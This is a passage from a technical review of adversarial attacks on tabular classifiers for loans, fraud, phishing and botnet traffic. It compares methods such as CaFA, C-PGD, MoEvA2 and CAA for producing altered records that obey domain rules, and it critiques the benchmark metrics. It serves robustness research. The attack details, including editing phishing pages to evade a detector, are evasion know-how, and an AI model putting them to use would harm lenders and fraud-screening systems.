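Keeping altered records close to real ones reduced the attack's success by almost half on the Adult dataset. On the phishing and forest cover datasets, it reduced success little or not at all, while every record FGSM produced was an outlier. An attack can therefore mislead these models without producing highly unusual records, at least by this test.

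Using a VAE alone isn't enough to keep altered records realistic. When the team ran PGD on the latent codes for Adult, 79.4% of the altered records were outliers, about as many as for FGSM. The penalty on ‖δ‖² also matters because large shifts move the codes into regions where the decoder was trained on few or no real records.

He and colleagues combine the two results by multiplying the success rate by the share of records that are not outliers. For Adult, this gives 42.6% for the VAE attack and 20.8% for FGSM. The product is exact only if success and outlier status are unrelated, and an attack may well succeed more often on the records it changes most. But the VAE attack would rank higher in any case. Even if every outlier had misled the network, 34.5% of the VAE attack's records would have done so without being outliers, and FGSM could reach 21.8% at most.

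The outlier test favors the attack. It measures distance in the same latent space that the attack uses, where the penalty on δ already discourages large moves, and it can't detect a conflict between fields that the encoder fails to capture. The cut-off also looks wrong. The printed formula compares the distance with 26.3, which is the threshold for the squared distance with 16 latent dimensions. It should use the square root, about 5.1. If the team's software follows the formula, some records that passed would fail a correct test. The same mistake could explain why FGSM produced no outliers on two datasets despite its large budget.

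The test also compares each record with the whole training set, regardless of label, so an altered record that is typical of the other class passes easily. This could happen here because training separates the codes by label, and the attack may move a record from one cluster to the other. In Adult, for example, a low earner's record could be altered until it describes a typical high earner. The test cannot show whether the network's new prediction for such a record is a mistake.

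The poor result on German Credit comes from a shortage of data. With only 1,000 records, the VAE rebuilt 74% of the categorical values correctly. Each record has 11 categorical fields in this version of the data, so the decoder got almost three wrong per record, on average, before any attack began. Many lenders have far more data, but a small clinic, a new marketplace or an outsider attacking them might not.

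The attack also changes more fields than an attacker might like. On Adult, it altered 4.66 of 12 fields on average. Four of the fields are numeric, and a decoder rarely reproduces a number exactly, so the attack probably alters all four and occasionally a categorical field. He and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the number of altered fields. A penalty on that number had almost no effect, and undoing the less useful changes afterwards helped in only one of their tests. A penalty on the size of the changes cut the success rate from 51% to 29% and still left an average of 4.55 fields altered.

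The method has no feature mask either, so the decoder can change a person's race or sex. Resetting those fields afterwards could leave the other fields inconsistent with them.

Some older attacks stay close to real data without a generative model. In their review, Dyrmishi and colleagues describe A2PM, which stores the combinations of categories that occur in the data and swaps one for another. If capacity were a category, A2PM would never produce a studio for twelve, but it also could not produce real combinations missing from its sample. Another study measured the distance from each altered record to the nearest real one. That test would not catch a studio for twelve, because the listing can match a real studio for two in every other field.

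### Likely in general, false in this case

Suppose an attack solved all these problems and changed the listing from a studio to a one-bedroom flat for four. Thousands of such flats exist, so the listing would pass any statistical test, but the first guests to arrive would still find a studio.

A consistency check compares a record with other people's records, but many checkers also have information about the individual case, s. For them, the relevant probability is P(X = x* | s), the probability that the record is accurate given that information. An income of $62,000 may be common among people who rent and want to borrow $10,000, but if the lender has a payslip that shows $48,000, the application is almost certainly inaccurate.

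Research on counterfactual explanations makes a similar distinction, because advice has to suit the person who receives it. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a record plausible if it lies in the region of real data, and feasible only if a path of existing records also connects it to the person's current one. *P²CE* (2026) addresses whether a new record is achievable for someone with a given set of attributes. For instance, telling a young applicant to have large investments would be unreasonable, since few people of that age do.

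Someone who lies on a form doesn't need such a path, because typing a false number takes the same time however far it is from the truth. The path matters when the checker has an earlier copy of the record. For example, an applicant might report renting and earning $48,000 in March, then owning a home and earning $95,000 in April. Each record is ordinary on its own, but very few people go from one to the other in a month. A hospital can compare records from two visits in the same way, and a marketplace can compare two versions of a listing.

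Records that are each likely on their own can also look suspicious as a group. Garmaise found evidence of misreporting in how many borrowers reported assets just above a round number. An attack that moves every record towards the most typical profiles could create a similar excess, which a lender could find by comparing this month's applications with last year's.

An unlikely record, on the other hand, may be true. A host might fit a studio with six bunk beds and rent it to school groups. A marketplace that automatically rejected every combination of values not found in its data would reject this listing, whereas one that asked for a photograph could confirm it the same day.

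## Rules that link fields, written by experts or mined from data

Explicit rules can separate impossible records from rare ones. A loan applicant cannot have more open credit accounts than total accounts, but a studio can have six bunk beds, though few do. If neither combination occurs in the data, a probability threshold treats them alike. Checking a rule doesn't require an estimate of how likely a record is, and a failed check shows which fields conflict. However, rules catch only the contradictions that someone has written down or that software has found.

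Structure rules concern one field at a time. In the invented loan record, the age and the term must be whole numbers, and housing must be one of three categories. After one-hot encoding, the housing rule requires that three columns each contain 0 or 1 and add up to 1. Relation rules link several fields, and an altered record can break a relation rule even if it satisfies every structure rule.

### The instalment and the accounts

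The monthly instalment on a loan depends on three other fields:

instalment = amount × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ),

where r is the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month costs $332.14 over 36 months and $222.44 over 60. If an attack changes the term to 60 and nothing else, the record still shows $332.14, enough to clear a debt of about $14,931. Each of the four values is ordinary, but no real loan could combine them.

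The rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts is looser than the loan formula, which allows only one instalment for a given amount, rate and term. The record has 6 open accounts out of 14, so an attacker could raise the open accounts to 14, or cut the total to 6, without breaking the rule. In practice, the loan formula needs a tolerance of about a cent, or rounding would make genuine loans fail.

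The instalment is a derived field, calculated from other fields by a fixed formula. An attack therefore has to recalculate it instead of changing it directly or freezing it. If the instalment were frozen, an applicant who wanted a 60-month term at the same rate would have to borrow $14,931.

Derived fields can also reverse the direction in which an attack should change another field. Suppose a model's default score rises by 0.010 for each extra month of a loan's term and by 0.002 for each extra dollar of the instalment. Extending the term from 36 to 37 months cuts the instalment by $7.46, which lowers the score by about 0.015. This outweighs the 0.010 increase from the longer term, so the score falls by about 0.005 overall.

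### Rules that experts write

In 2021, Thibault Simonetto and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg proposed a small language for writing rules of this kind. A formula compares two expressions or requires a value to come from a list, and "and" and "or" join formulas together. The expressions use arithmetic on constants, the altered record's values and the original record's values. The loan record might have these rules:

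- open accounts ≤ total accounts
- age ≥ original age
- (term = 36 and instalment = 0.033214 × amount) or (term = 60 and instalment = 0.022244 × amount)

The third rule assumes a lender that offers only two terms, both at 1% a month. Formulas can refer to the original record, so the language can also express a mask. For example, "age = original age" prevents changes to the age field.

In TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022), team member Maxime Cordy explained that the work was motivated by a study of real financial models, which showed that attacks needed to take such rules into account. The team also converted the formulas into penalties that an attack can minimise.

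Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, build the rules into the attack's steps. An expert sorts linked fields into families and picks a representative for each, such as the number of packets sent over a network connection. Each round then works as follows:

1. Find the changeable field with the largest gradient.
2. If it belongs to a family, change the family's representative.
3. Recalculate the other fields in the family, or move them into the range that the representative allows.
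4. If the total change exceeds the budget, halve the step and try again.

A family of fields might hold the minimum, average and maximum of a day's card payments. If a cardholder has made payments of $20, $30, $100 and $250 and then makes one of $10, the minimum falls to $10, the average falls from $100 to $82 and the maximum stays at $250. In other families the fields must add up to 1, such as the shares of a website's traffic that are text, images and other content.

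FENCE follows the stated rules, but it may not choose the best step. It sets the size and direction of the representative field's change from that field's gradient alone, so it can make the same mistake as in the 37-month loan example.

Chernikova and Oprea tested an attack on a neural network trained to detect botnets, groups of infected computers under an attacker's control. The network used 756 traffic statistics, and the attacker could influence 432 of them, but only by adding connections. The botnet's existing activity was therefore preserved, and totals and maxima could rise but not fall. Before the attack, the network correctly flagged 397 of 407 malicious examples.

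At the largest ℓ2 distance limit reported, 16, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. At any distance above 10, it needed no more than 12 added connections. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.98 to 0.77 at a distance of 10 and to 0.12 at 12. Two simpler attacks that chose fields at random did poorly. Links between hundreds of fields therefore gave this network little protection against an attacker who knew how to preserve them.

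Setting up these rules takes experts' time. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, point out that writing rules as formulas usually requires someone who knows the subject. FENCE also needs new families and representatives for each application. In 2025, Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud wrote in *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* that there was still no general technique for adapting a given attack to any new table with rules.

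### Mining rules by elimination

Software can save some of that work by inferring rules from genuine records. An algorithm that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984 starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a genuine record breaks. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to tables with categories and numbers.

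One of their examples concerns network traffic, which uses either of two protocols, TCP or UDP. In the example, the service SSH runs only over TCP, NTP runs only over UDP, and DNS runs over both. The data contain all four permitted pairs. Each candidate rule names some protocols and some services and requires a record to match at least one of them:

| Candidate rule | Genuine pair that breaks it | Result |
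|---|---|---|
| TCP, or SSH | UDP with DNS | Deleted |
| TCP, or DNS or NTP | None | Kept; rejects UDP with SSH |
| UDP, or SSH or DNS | None | Kept; rejects TCP with NTP |

The two surviving rules in the table exclude exactly the two impossible pairs. Finding them required no examples of impossible records, which is useful because ordinary datasets contain none.

The strictness of the surviving rules depends on how many values a rule may list for each field. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that if a rule can list all but one of a field's values, the surviving rules accept only the training records, which amounts to memorising them. The surviving rules are as permissive as possible when a rule can list only one value per field, and the team chose this setting for its experiments, partly to model the least restricted attacker.

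The permissive setting misses many invalid records. In the network example, it learns no rules because genuine pairs break all six candidates, so UDP with SSH passes. With ten fields, a record satisfies a rule if at least one field matches the rule's list for that field. The algorithm also has to group continuous numbers into ranges, so the rules cannot detect a change within a range.

Sheatsley and colleagues learned 5,330 rules from network traffic with 11 fields and 1,995 from phishing websites with 10 fields. They confirmed that some of the network rules matched what experts already knew, such as that a rejected connection carries no data. Other rules described how attackers had behaved, including a pattern of failed connections typical of network scanning. An attacker could abandon that pattern, so the rule does not limit what traffic can exist.

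The team then attacked the models with PGD and found that up to 82% of the altered records broke the learned rules. They used a solver, software that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to try to repair these records by changing at most 20% of the fields. Enforcing the rules helped the defender most on the phishing data, where it restored 34% of the model's accuracy. The researchers concluded that rules make such domains naturally more robust than images.

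Much of the restored accuracy may reflect the limits of one repair method, because the team counted every record the solver could not repair as one the model had classified correctly. The solver failed on about 40% of PGD's phishing records. It could nearly always repair records produced by the team's own attack, which changes only the most influential field at each step.

### Conditions that cannot hold together

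Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, use a different kind of rule from database research. A denial constraint is a set of conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For loans, one such set would be:

same amount, same rate, same term, different instalment.

If the lender's data contain a genuine loan of $10,000 at 12% a year over 60 months, this constraint catches the altered record with an instalment of $332.14, without anyone having to know the loan formula. A constraint that compares sizes can work without an exact match. If two loans have the same amount and rate, the one with the longer term must have a lower instalment, so the altered record conflicts with the applicant's original one.

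The mining software, FastADC, keeps a constraint even if up to 1% of the data violate it, whereas one typing error can make Valiant's algorithm delete a useful rule. FastADC also works on the original numbers instead of ranges. To save time, Ben-Tov and colleagues limited it to comparing a field with the same field in another record. It therefore cannot directly express the rule that open accounts must not exceed total accounts, and has to approximate it through comparisons with other applicants.

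They call a set of rules complete if every genuine record satisfies it, and sound if every record that satisfies it is genuine. Suppose nobody under 21 in a lender's data has borrowed more than $20,000, and the software turns this into a rule. Any set with this rule is incomplete, because it would reject a genuine application from a 20-year-old for $25,000. A set that contains only the rule about open and total accounts is unsound, because it accepts the 60-month loan with the wrong instalment.

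Either property is easy to achieve alone. An empty set of rules is complete, and a set that rejects everything is sound. To estimate completeness, the researchers measured the share of unseen genuine records that passed. For soundness, they took records that passed, altered each one to break a hand-written "golden" rule, and counted how often the mined rules detected the alteration. These are results for Bank, a dataset about which customers bought a banking product:

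| Mined rules | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Valiant's algorithm again ran in its permissive setting because stricter ones would have taken too long, and its rules missed over 90% of the deliberate errors. The chosen denial constraints caught three-quarters of the errors but also rejected 11.7% of genuine customers. A bank that screened applications with these constraints would turn such customers away or have to re-examine them.

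The soundness figures also depend on the golden rules, some of which are doubtful. One requires every student to be single and no older than 35, and another requires administrators to have secondary education. A married 40-year-old student breaks a pattern in this dataset but could exist, so part of the score measures how well the mined rules reproduce the dataset's patterns.

### CaFA's three stages

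CaFA mines denial constraints once, before any attack. It ranks them, favouring rules that are short, well supported and rarely violated, and keeps the best 5,000. It then pairs each constraint with the training record that best satisfies it, so the attack does not have to compare every altered record with the whole dataset.

It then alters a record with TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables. TabPGD scales each step to the field's range and moves no number by more than a thirtieth of that range. For an income field that runs from $0 to $200,000, the limit is about $6,667. TabPGD rounds whole-number fields after each step. For categories, it adds up the gradients over successive steps and switches to the category with the largest total, so the record never contains a fraction of a category. The limit on numbers does not apply to categories, so a field can switch to any of its categories, however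 different.

An optional step reduces the number of altered fields. After each successful run, it freezes the field that contributed least to the attack and runs TabPGD again, up to 30 times. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the size and number of changes as a proxy for the attacker's effort and don't estimate the effort needed to change each field.

In the last stage, the Z3 solver repairs any broken rules. It may change at most half the fields. A search finds the smallest number it needs to change, because every repair risks undoing the change that misled the model.

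The researchers attacked two kinds of neural network on Phishing, Bank and Adult. Phishing and Bank contain only the 10 and 11 fields that had worked best for prediction, while Adult has 13. The table shows the results for the standard networks, with the field-reducing step included:

| | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled the model before repair | 94.0% | 78.1% | 87.5% |
| Also rule-compliant before repair | 47.4% | 16.0% | 20.4% |
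| Misled the model after repair | 63.5% | 44.7% | 65.2% |
| Also rule-compliant after repair | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| Average fields altered in successful records | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

Repairing the altered records to follow the rules stopped many of them from misleading the model, but enough of the others became valid to raise the final success rate on every dataset. Ordinary PGD misled all three networks every time, but fewer than 5% of its records obeyed the rules. MOEVA, a genetic search with access to the same rules, had success rates of 43.5%, 8.8% and 20.5%. The Bank network was already wrong about 11% of unaltered records, so MOEVA may have achieved nothing there.

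The step that freezes fields reduced the average number of altered fields on both datasets. On Adult, the average fell from 5.1 to 3.2 while the success rate stayed at about 32%. On Phishing, it fell from 5.5 to 3.1, but the success rate also fell, from 67.0% to 58.5%.

These percentages measure compliance with the mined rules, but a record can comply with the rules and still be impossible. To test whether the altered records were possible, Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 11 real phishing pages that their network had detected and tried to edit each one by hand to match the altered fields. They succeeded for up to about 55% of the pages, which then evaded the network while looking the same to a visitor.

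The mined rules did not contribute to that result, since a version of CaFA that only kept the number of altered fields low did as well without them. The rules captured coarse links, such as the fact that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed finer ones between the proportions of different kinds of hyperlink. With only 11 pages, each page accounts for nine percentage points, so the test could not have detected a small benefit. It does show that an altered record can satisfy thousands of mined rules and still be impossible to produce.

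### Whether rules make a model more robust

Ben-Tov and colleagues dispute the conclusion that Sheatsley and colleagues drew from their experiments. On the phishing data, both attacks in the 2021 study succeeded 60% of the time once the altered records had to obey Valiant's rules. For PGD, the solver repaired only 60% of the records, but all of those misled the model. For the attack that changed one field at a time, the solver repaired every record, but only 60% misled the model.

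CaFA reached 87.6% on the same dataset under the same kind of rules. Before repair its success rate was already 77.7%. A comparison across all three datasets, with Ben-Tov and colleagues' own networks and Valiant's rules, suggests how much depends on the attack:

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PGD, then repair | 67.1% | 26.9% | 51.2% |
| CaFA | 87.6% | 87.8% | 83.2% |

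On Bank, someone who tried only PGD would have concluded that the rules stopped almost three-quarters of attacks. CaFA succeeded more than three times as often as PGD, so most of that apparent protection came from PGD's difficulty with tabular data.

The comparison with the original study is less exact. Sheatsley and colleagues had not released their code, and when Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2021 version of PGD, it reached only 32.4% instead of 60%. The two teams also grouped continuous values into ranges by different methods. But the disagreement doesn't depend on a precise match, because a 60% success rate shows only that an attacker can do at least that well. The 2021 study used permissive rules to represent the least restricted attacker, and its argument depended on an attack that made good use of that freedom.

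CaFA does succeed less often under stricter rules. On Bank, its success rate fell from about 78% to about 30% as Ben-Tov and colleagues replaced a poor set of denial constraints with a much better one. This supports part of the earlier claim, that links between fields can rule out many attacks if the rules describe those links accurately. But some of the fall may come from rules that forbid unusual but possible records, since the chosen set rejected 11.7% of genuine records.

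The rules did not change the model in either study. The model still produces the same wrong output for an impossible record, so the rules help only if the attacker cannot submit that record or if software rejects it.

### Testing kernel machines with CaFA

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* used CaFA to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to the training records. It tested two kinds: kernel ridge regression, and a recursive feature machine, which also learns which combinations of fields matter. The table gives each model's accuracy before the attack and after repair, when numeric fields could move by up to 3% of their range:

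| Model | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 94.8% → 38.1% | 87.8% → 80.8% | 84.3% → 61.3% |
| Kernel ridge regression | 92.6% → 36.8% | 89.7% → 85.6% | 72.4% → 45.4% |
| Recursive feature machine | 95.2% → 56.4% | 89.7% → 66.2% | 80.8% → 33.7% |

The study concludes that kernel machines are more robust on Phishing and Bank and less robust on Adult. At this budget, however, only the recursive feature machine was more robust than the neural network on Phishing, and only kernel ridge regression was on Bank. In each case, the other kernel machine did worse than the neural network.

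The accuracies are also hard to compare because the study calculated them only on records that obeyed the mined rules. Suppose CaFA alters 1,000 records for each of two models. For the first model, 900 of the altered records obey the rules, and it misclassifies 450 of them. For the second, only 100 obey the rules, and it misclassifies 50. Both models have an accuracy of 50%, although nine times as many attacks succeeded against the first.

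This selection seems to have affected the results. At the largest budget on Bank, the accuracy of kernel ridge regression rose from 89.7% before the attack to 91.9% after the attack but before repair, even though the attack was meant to cause errors. This is most likely because the records that obeyed the rules were easier to classify. About 88% of the customers in Bank did not buy the product, so a model that always predicted "no" would also be about 88% accurate and look almost immune to attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid the selection problem by counting rule-compliant successes as a share of all the records attacked.

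## Applying the rules during the attack or after it

A tester with a list of rules still has to decide when to apply them. Take the invented record with the loan cut to $9,500 and the instalment still at $332.14 instead of $315.54. The tester can deal with it in four ways:

- discard it when the attack has finished, so that it doesn't count as a success
- add a penalty to the attack's objective, based on the $16.60 gap, so that the search favours records that obey the formula
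- repair it after each step, by resetting the instalment to $315.54 before the attack goes on
- keep it, but count it for less when adding up the successes.

Discarding and discounting leave the attack unchanged. They measure how often an attack designed without the rules produces valid records, which may be almost never. Only penalties and repairs represent an attacker who knows that the lender's software rejects wrong instalments and would therefore correct the instalment.

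### Turning a rule into a penalty

To penalise a broken rule, the attack needs a number that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves away from it. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, gave a conversion for each kind of formula in their rule language:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
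| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny number |
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a is on a list of permitted values | Distance from a to the nearest value on the list |
| Two rules joined by "and" | Sum of the two penalties |
| Two rules joined by "or" | Smaller of the two penalties |

For Lending Club loans, the term must be 36 or 60 months, and open accounts must not exceed total accounts. The penalty is therefore

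min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open − total).

A record with a term of 50 months and 8 open accounts out of a total of 6 has a penalty of 10 + 2 = 12. Following the penalty's gradient moves the term towards 60, the nearer permitted value, and the two account numbers towards each other. A pass-or-fail check doesn't indicate which way to change the record.

A penalty doesn't guarantee compliance, though. The attack may leave a small violation in place if doing so raises the model's error by more than the penalty. Equations are especially hard to satisfy, because a gradient step rarely lands on the exact value. An instalment of $315.60 has a penalty of only 0.06 but would fail a check to the nearest cent.

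### C-PGD and MoEvA2

The 2021 team built two attacks on these penalties. C-PGD, the constrained version of PGD, looks for the change δ within the budget that maximises

error(x + δ) − Σ penalty(x + δ, rule),

where the sum runs over all the rules. Where a penalty has no usable gradient, C-PGD repairs the fields concerned after each step.

MoEvA2, which later papers call MOEVA, is a genetic search with three goals: a low probability for the class the attacker wants to avoid, a short distance from the original and a total penalty of zero. The older attack on the Luxembourg bank combined its goals in a weighted sum, which required choosing weights. MoEvA2 keeps the goals separate and favours versions of the record for which no other version is better on one goal without being worse on another. It starts from copies of the original record, which already satisfies the rules.

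Simonetto and colleagues tried both attacks on 4,000 Lending Club records from the class that a lender would reject. They also tried plain PGD, with and without a solver to repair the results afterwards. These are the shares of records on which each attack succeeded against a neural network:

| Attack | Obeyed the rules and the budget | Misled the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
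| PGD, then a solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |

Running PGD and discarding the invalid records would have made this network look perfectly robust, but a search that used the rules misled it on almost every loan. The C-PGD figures also suggest that obeying the rules and misleading the model work against each other. If the two were unrelated, about 13.6% of the records would have done both.

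C-PGD never succeeded on botnet traffic, which has 360 rules between fields, while MoEvA2 always did. According to the team, C-PGD failed because each rule adds its own gradient, and these gradients can point in opposite directions. MoEvA2 needs no gradient, so it also works on random forests, but less well. Against them, it succeeded on 41.51% of the loans and 5.41% of the botnet records.

### CAPGD and CAA

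Searching is slow, and in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) Simonetto and colleagues went back to gradients. They suspected that C-PGD had failed partly because its steps shrink on a fixed schedule, whether or not the attack is making progress. Their replacement, CAPGD, makes four changes:

1. It starts with large steps and halves them only when progress stalls, for example when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have improved the objective.
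2. It uses momentum, so each step is a blend of the new direction and the previous move.
3. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
4. After every step, it repairs rules that set one field equal to a formula, by overwriting that field with the formula's result.

The repair doesn't check whether the new value breaks another rule. It can also push the record outside the budget, and the next step then has to bring it back.

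CAA, the Constrained Adaptive Attack of the title, runs CAPGD first and then uses MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. The team tested all these attacks on five designs of neural network for tables. They attacked only records that the model had classified correctly and measured robust accuracy, the share of records in the critical class that the model still gets right after the attack. An altered record that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack. On Lending Club data the results were:

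| Network | Before attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

C-PGD had no success here, while CAPGD, with the same ten steps, reduced the accuracy of three networks to nearly zero. CAA matched or beat every other attack in 19 of the 20 network-dataset pairings. It was also up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, because CAPGD quickly succeeded on the easy records.

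Simonetto and colleagues removed the changes one at a time to see which mattered. Without the repair, CAPGD left TabNet with 30.4% accuracy on Lending Club, compared with 6.3% with it, but results on the other datasets hardly changed. This fits the datasets' rules, since Lending Club has equations such as the loan formula, which a penalty almost never satisfies exactly, whereas the phishing rules are inequalities and if-then conditions. The adaptive steps helped the attack much more widely. On phishing links, TabTransformer kept 34.6% accuracy without them and 10.9% with them.

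CAPGD still failed completely on the botnet data. To see why, the team kept only the 324 rules that require one traffic statistic not to exceed another, and varied how many of them applied. CAPGD lowered TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 43.0% with a tenth of those rules, but only to 84.5% with half and 95.3% with all of them. The rules clearly obstructed the gradient attack, but they gave the network no real protection, because CAA, which includes a genetic search, reduced its accuracy to 0.0% under all 360 rules.

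The length of the search also matters. On the botnet data, RLN's accuracy was still 94.0% after the usual 100 generations but fell to zero after 1,000. Two other networks, TabTransformer and STG, still had about 95% accuracy after the longer search. A longer search can also make the attack less successful. On Lending Club, it raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 10.5%. The team thinks the algorithm discarded successful records while balancing its three goals. With a population ten times as large, the attack's success rate no longer fell.

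Tree models were vulnerable too. A direct attack on Lending Club cut XGBoost from 68.3% to 9.1% and a random forest from 64.3% to 22.3%. Records made to mislead neural networks were even more effective against the random forest, cutting it to 5.3%. That figure comes from the most effective of five source networks, and a real attacker might not know which one to choose.

### One attack against 200 models

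In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) then ran CAA against more than 200 neural networks. They added a malware dataset to the four datasets from the attack study and varied the networks' design, training method and use of synthetic training records.

Accuracy before the attack was a poor guide to robustness. On phishing links, the five designs with standard training scored between 92.5% and 94.4% before the attack and between 8.9% and 58.0% after it. RLN, the most accurate of the five before the attack, fell to 10.8%.

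Among networks with standard training, robustness to an attack that ignores the rules had no relationship to robustness once the rules applied. Simonetto and colleagues say that ignoring the rules overstates robustness, but it can also understate it, depending on how the tester counts impossible records. Counting them as successful attacks makes the model look weaker than it is. The model looks stronger than it is if the tester rejects them and never tries an attack that obeys the rules.

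The malware networks lost almost no accuracy, and the team calls them completely robust. That claim may be too strong, given how a longer search affected RLN on the botnet data. The malware records have 24,222 features, and each rule involves most of them, so any search for adversarial examples is hard.

In the benchmark, there was also no type of synthetic data that worked best everywhere. Records from CTGAN, the generator for mixed tables, gave the best ordinary accuracy. Cutmix, the simplest method, makes a new record by mixing the fields of two real records from the same class. Combined with training on adversarial examples, it gave the best robustness most often, in 7 of 20 cases.

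### Adjustable penalties and diffusion

C-PGD gives every rule the same weight throughout the attack. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, let the weights differ and adjust as the attack runs. If a record misses a rule by v, the rule adds

λv + ½ρv²

to the total that the attack minimises. The number ρ sets how sharply large violations count, and λ rises for as long as the rule stays broken. Suppose a record has two more open accounts than total accounts, so v = 2. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the cost is 3. If λ has risen to 2.5 a few rounds later, the same violation costs 7. A tester can also give a larger ρ to rules that the checking software enforces strictly.

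The main attack by Nishad and colleagues computes one change and adds it to many records, so the attacker doesn't have to start again for each one. They report success rates 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points above the strongest earlier method, in at most a forty-fifth of the time. But when an equation links the fields, a change that satisfies it in one record may break it in another. Cutting a loan by $1,000 at 1% a month lowers the instalment by $33.21 over 36 months but by $22.24 over 60, so the same changes to loan and instalment can't satisfy the loan formula for both loans. The researchers also have a version that computes a separate change for each record.

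Repairs have a different weakness, since a repaired record can satisfy every rule and still not resemble any real case. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from real data. Their method takes several PGD steps, then passes the record through the diffusion model in stages to make it more like real data. After each stage, it moves the record slightly in the direction that most reduces the rule violations. The method alternates this refinement with further PGD steps.

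The method works with any smooth formula, including ones that would be hard for a solver. It can fail if PGD has already moved the record too far from real data, which could happen in an attack with a large budget. On a two-dimensional test problem, Dogoulis and colleagues showed that from such a starting point the refinement settles at the nearest low point instead of the best one.

### Four tests with the same budget

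Most of these studies introduce a new attack, so the attack and the treatment of the rules change together. *FraudBench*, from August 2026, separates them by keeping the model, the data and the budget the same and changing only how the rules and the attacker's powers enter the test. It has four versions, or protocols:

1. The attack ignores the rules, and every altered record goes to the model.
2. The same attack runs, but a filter removes records that break a rule.
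3. The attack repairs certain rules after every step.
4. The attack repairs those rules and also respects a mask.

The main experiments attack a neural network with CAPGD, whose own rule handling is removed for the first two protocols. The attack runs for ten steps and can change each numeric field by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. The four datasets are Lending Club loans, online payments from the IEEE-CIS competition, simulated card payments called Sparkov, and real card payments with anonymous fields. Nobody can write meaningful rules for anonymous fields, so the last dataset serves as a control, and filtering changed nothing there, as expected.

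On Lending Club, the repair recalculates the instalment. On the two other datasets with rules, it restores valid categories by setting the largest entry in each one-hot group to 1 and the rest to 0. An attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer and the record obeys all the rules. The table gives the average number of successes over three runs:

| Dataset | No rules in the attack | Filter afterwards | Repair | Repair and mask |
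|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On Lending Club, a lender who filters out invalid records after the attack would expect about four successful attacks, while an attacker who recalculates the instalment has thousands. The model and the budget are the same in both cases, so the count after filtering is low because the attack fails to produce valid records. The counts are not comparable between datasets because the test sets differ in size. By the stated split, the Lending Club test set has about 26,800 loans, including some 5,400 defaults, and the IEEE-CIS test set has about 11,800 payments, including some 410 frauds.

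By this definition, an altered record also counts if it makes a good borrower look like a defaulter, which no borrower would want. CAA avoids this problem by attacking only records in the class that an attacker would try to escape.

*FraudBench* also measures how well the model ranks the risky records, using the area under the precision–recall curve:

| Dataset | Unaltered | No rules in the attack | Filter afterwards | Repair | Repair and mask |
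|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

The three identical Lending Club scores of 0.105 are about as low as this measure can go. The exact floor depends on the share of defaults in the test set. When a fifth of borrowers default, a model that ranks every defaulter below everyone else scores about 0.107. The attack had therefore reversed the ranking almost completely in all three cases. Once that has happened, the score can't get any worse, so the identical scores don't establish that repairs and masks made no difference. Only the counts show how many of the attacks obeyed the rules.

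The filtered scores are misleading for another reason. *FraudBench* describes them as scores on the records that pass the filter, but on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov almost none passed, and the scores match those for unaltered data to three decimal places. The software probably restored the original record wherever the altered one broke a rule, as TabularBench does. If so, the filtered score mostly measures how the model performs when it is not under attack.

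### Why a mask can raise or lower the count

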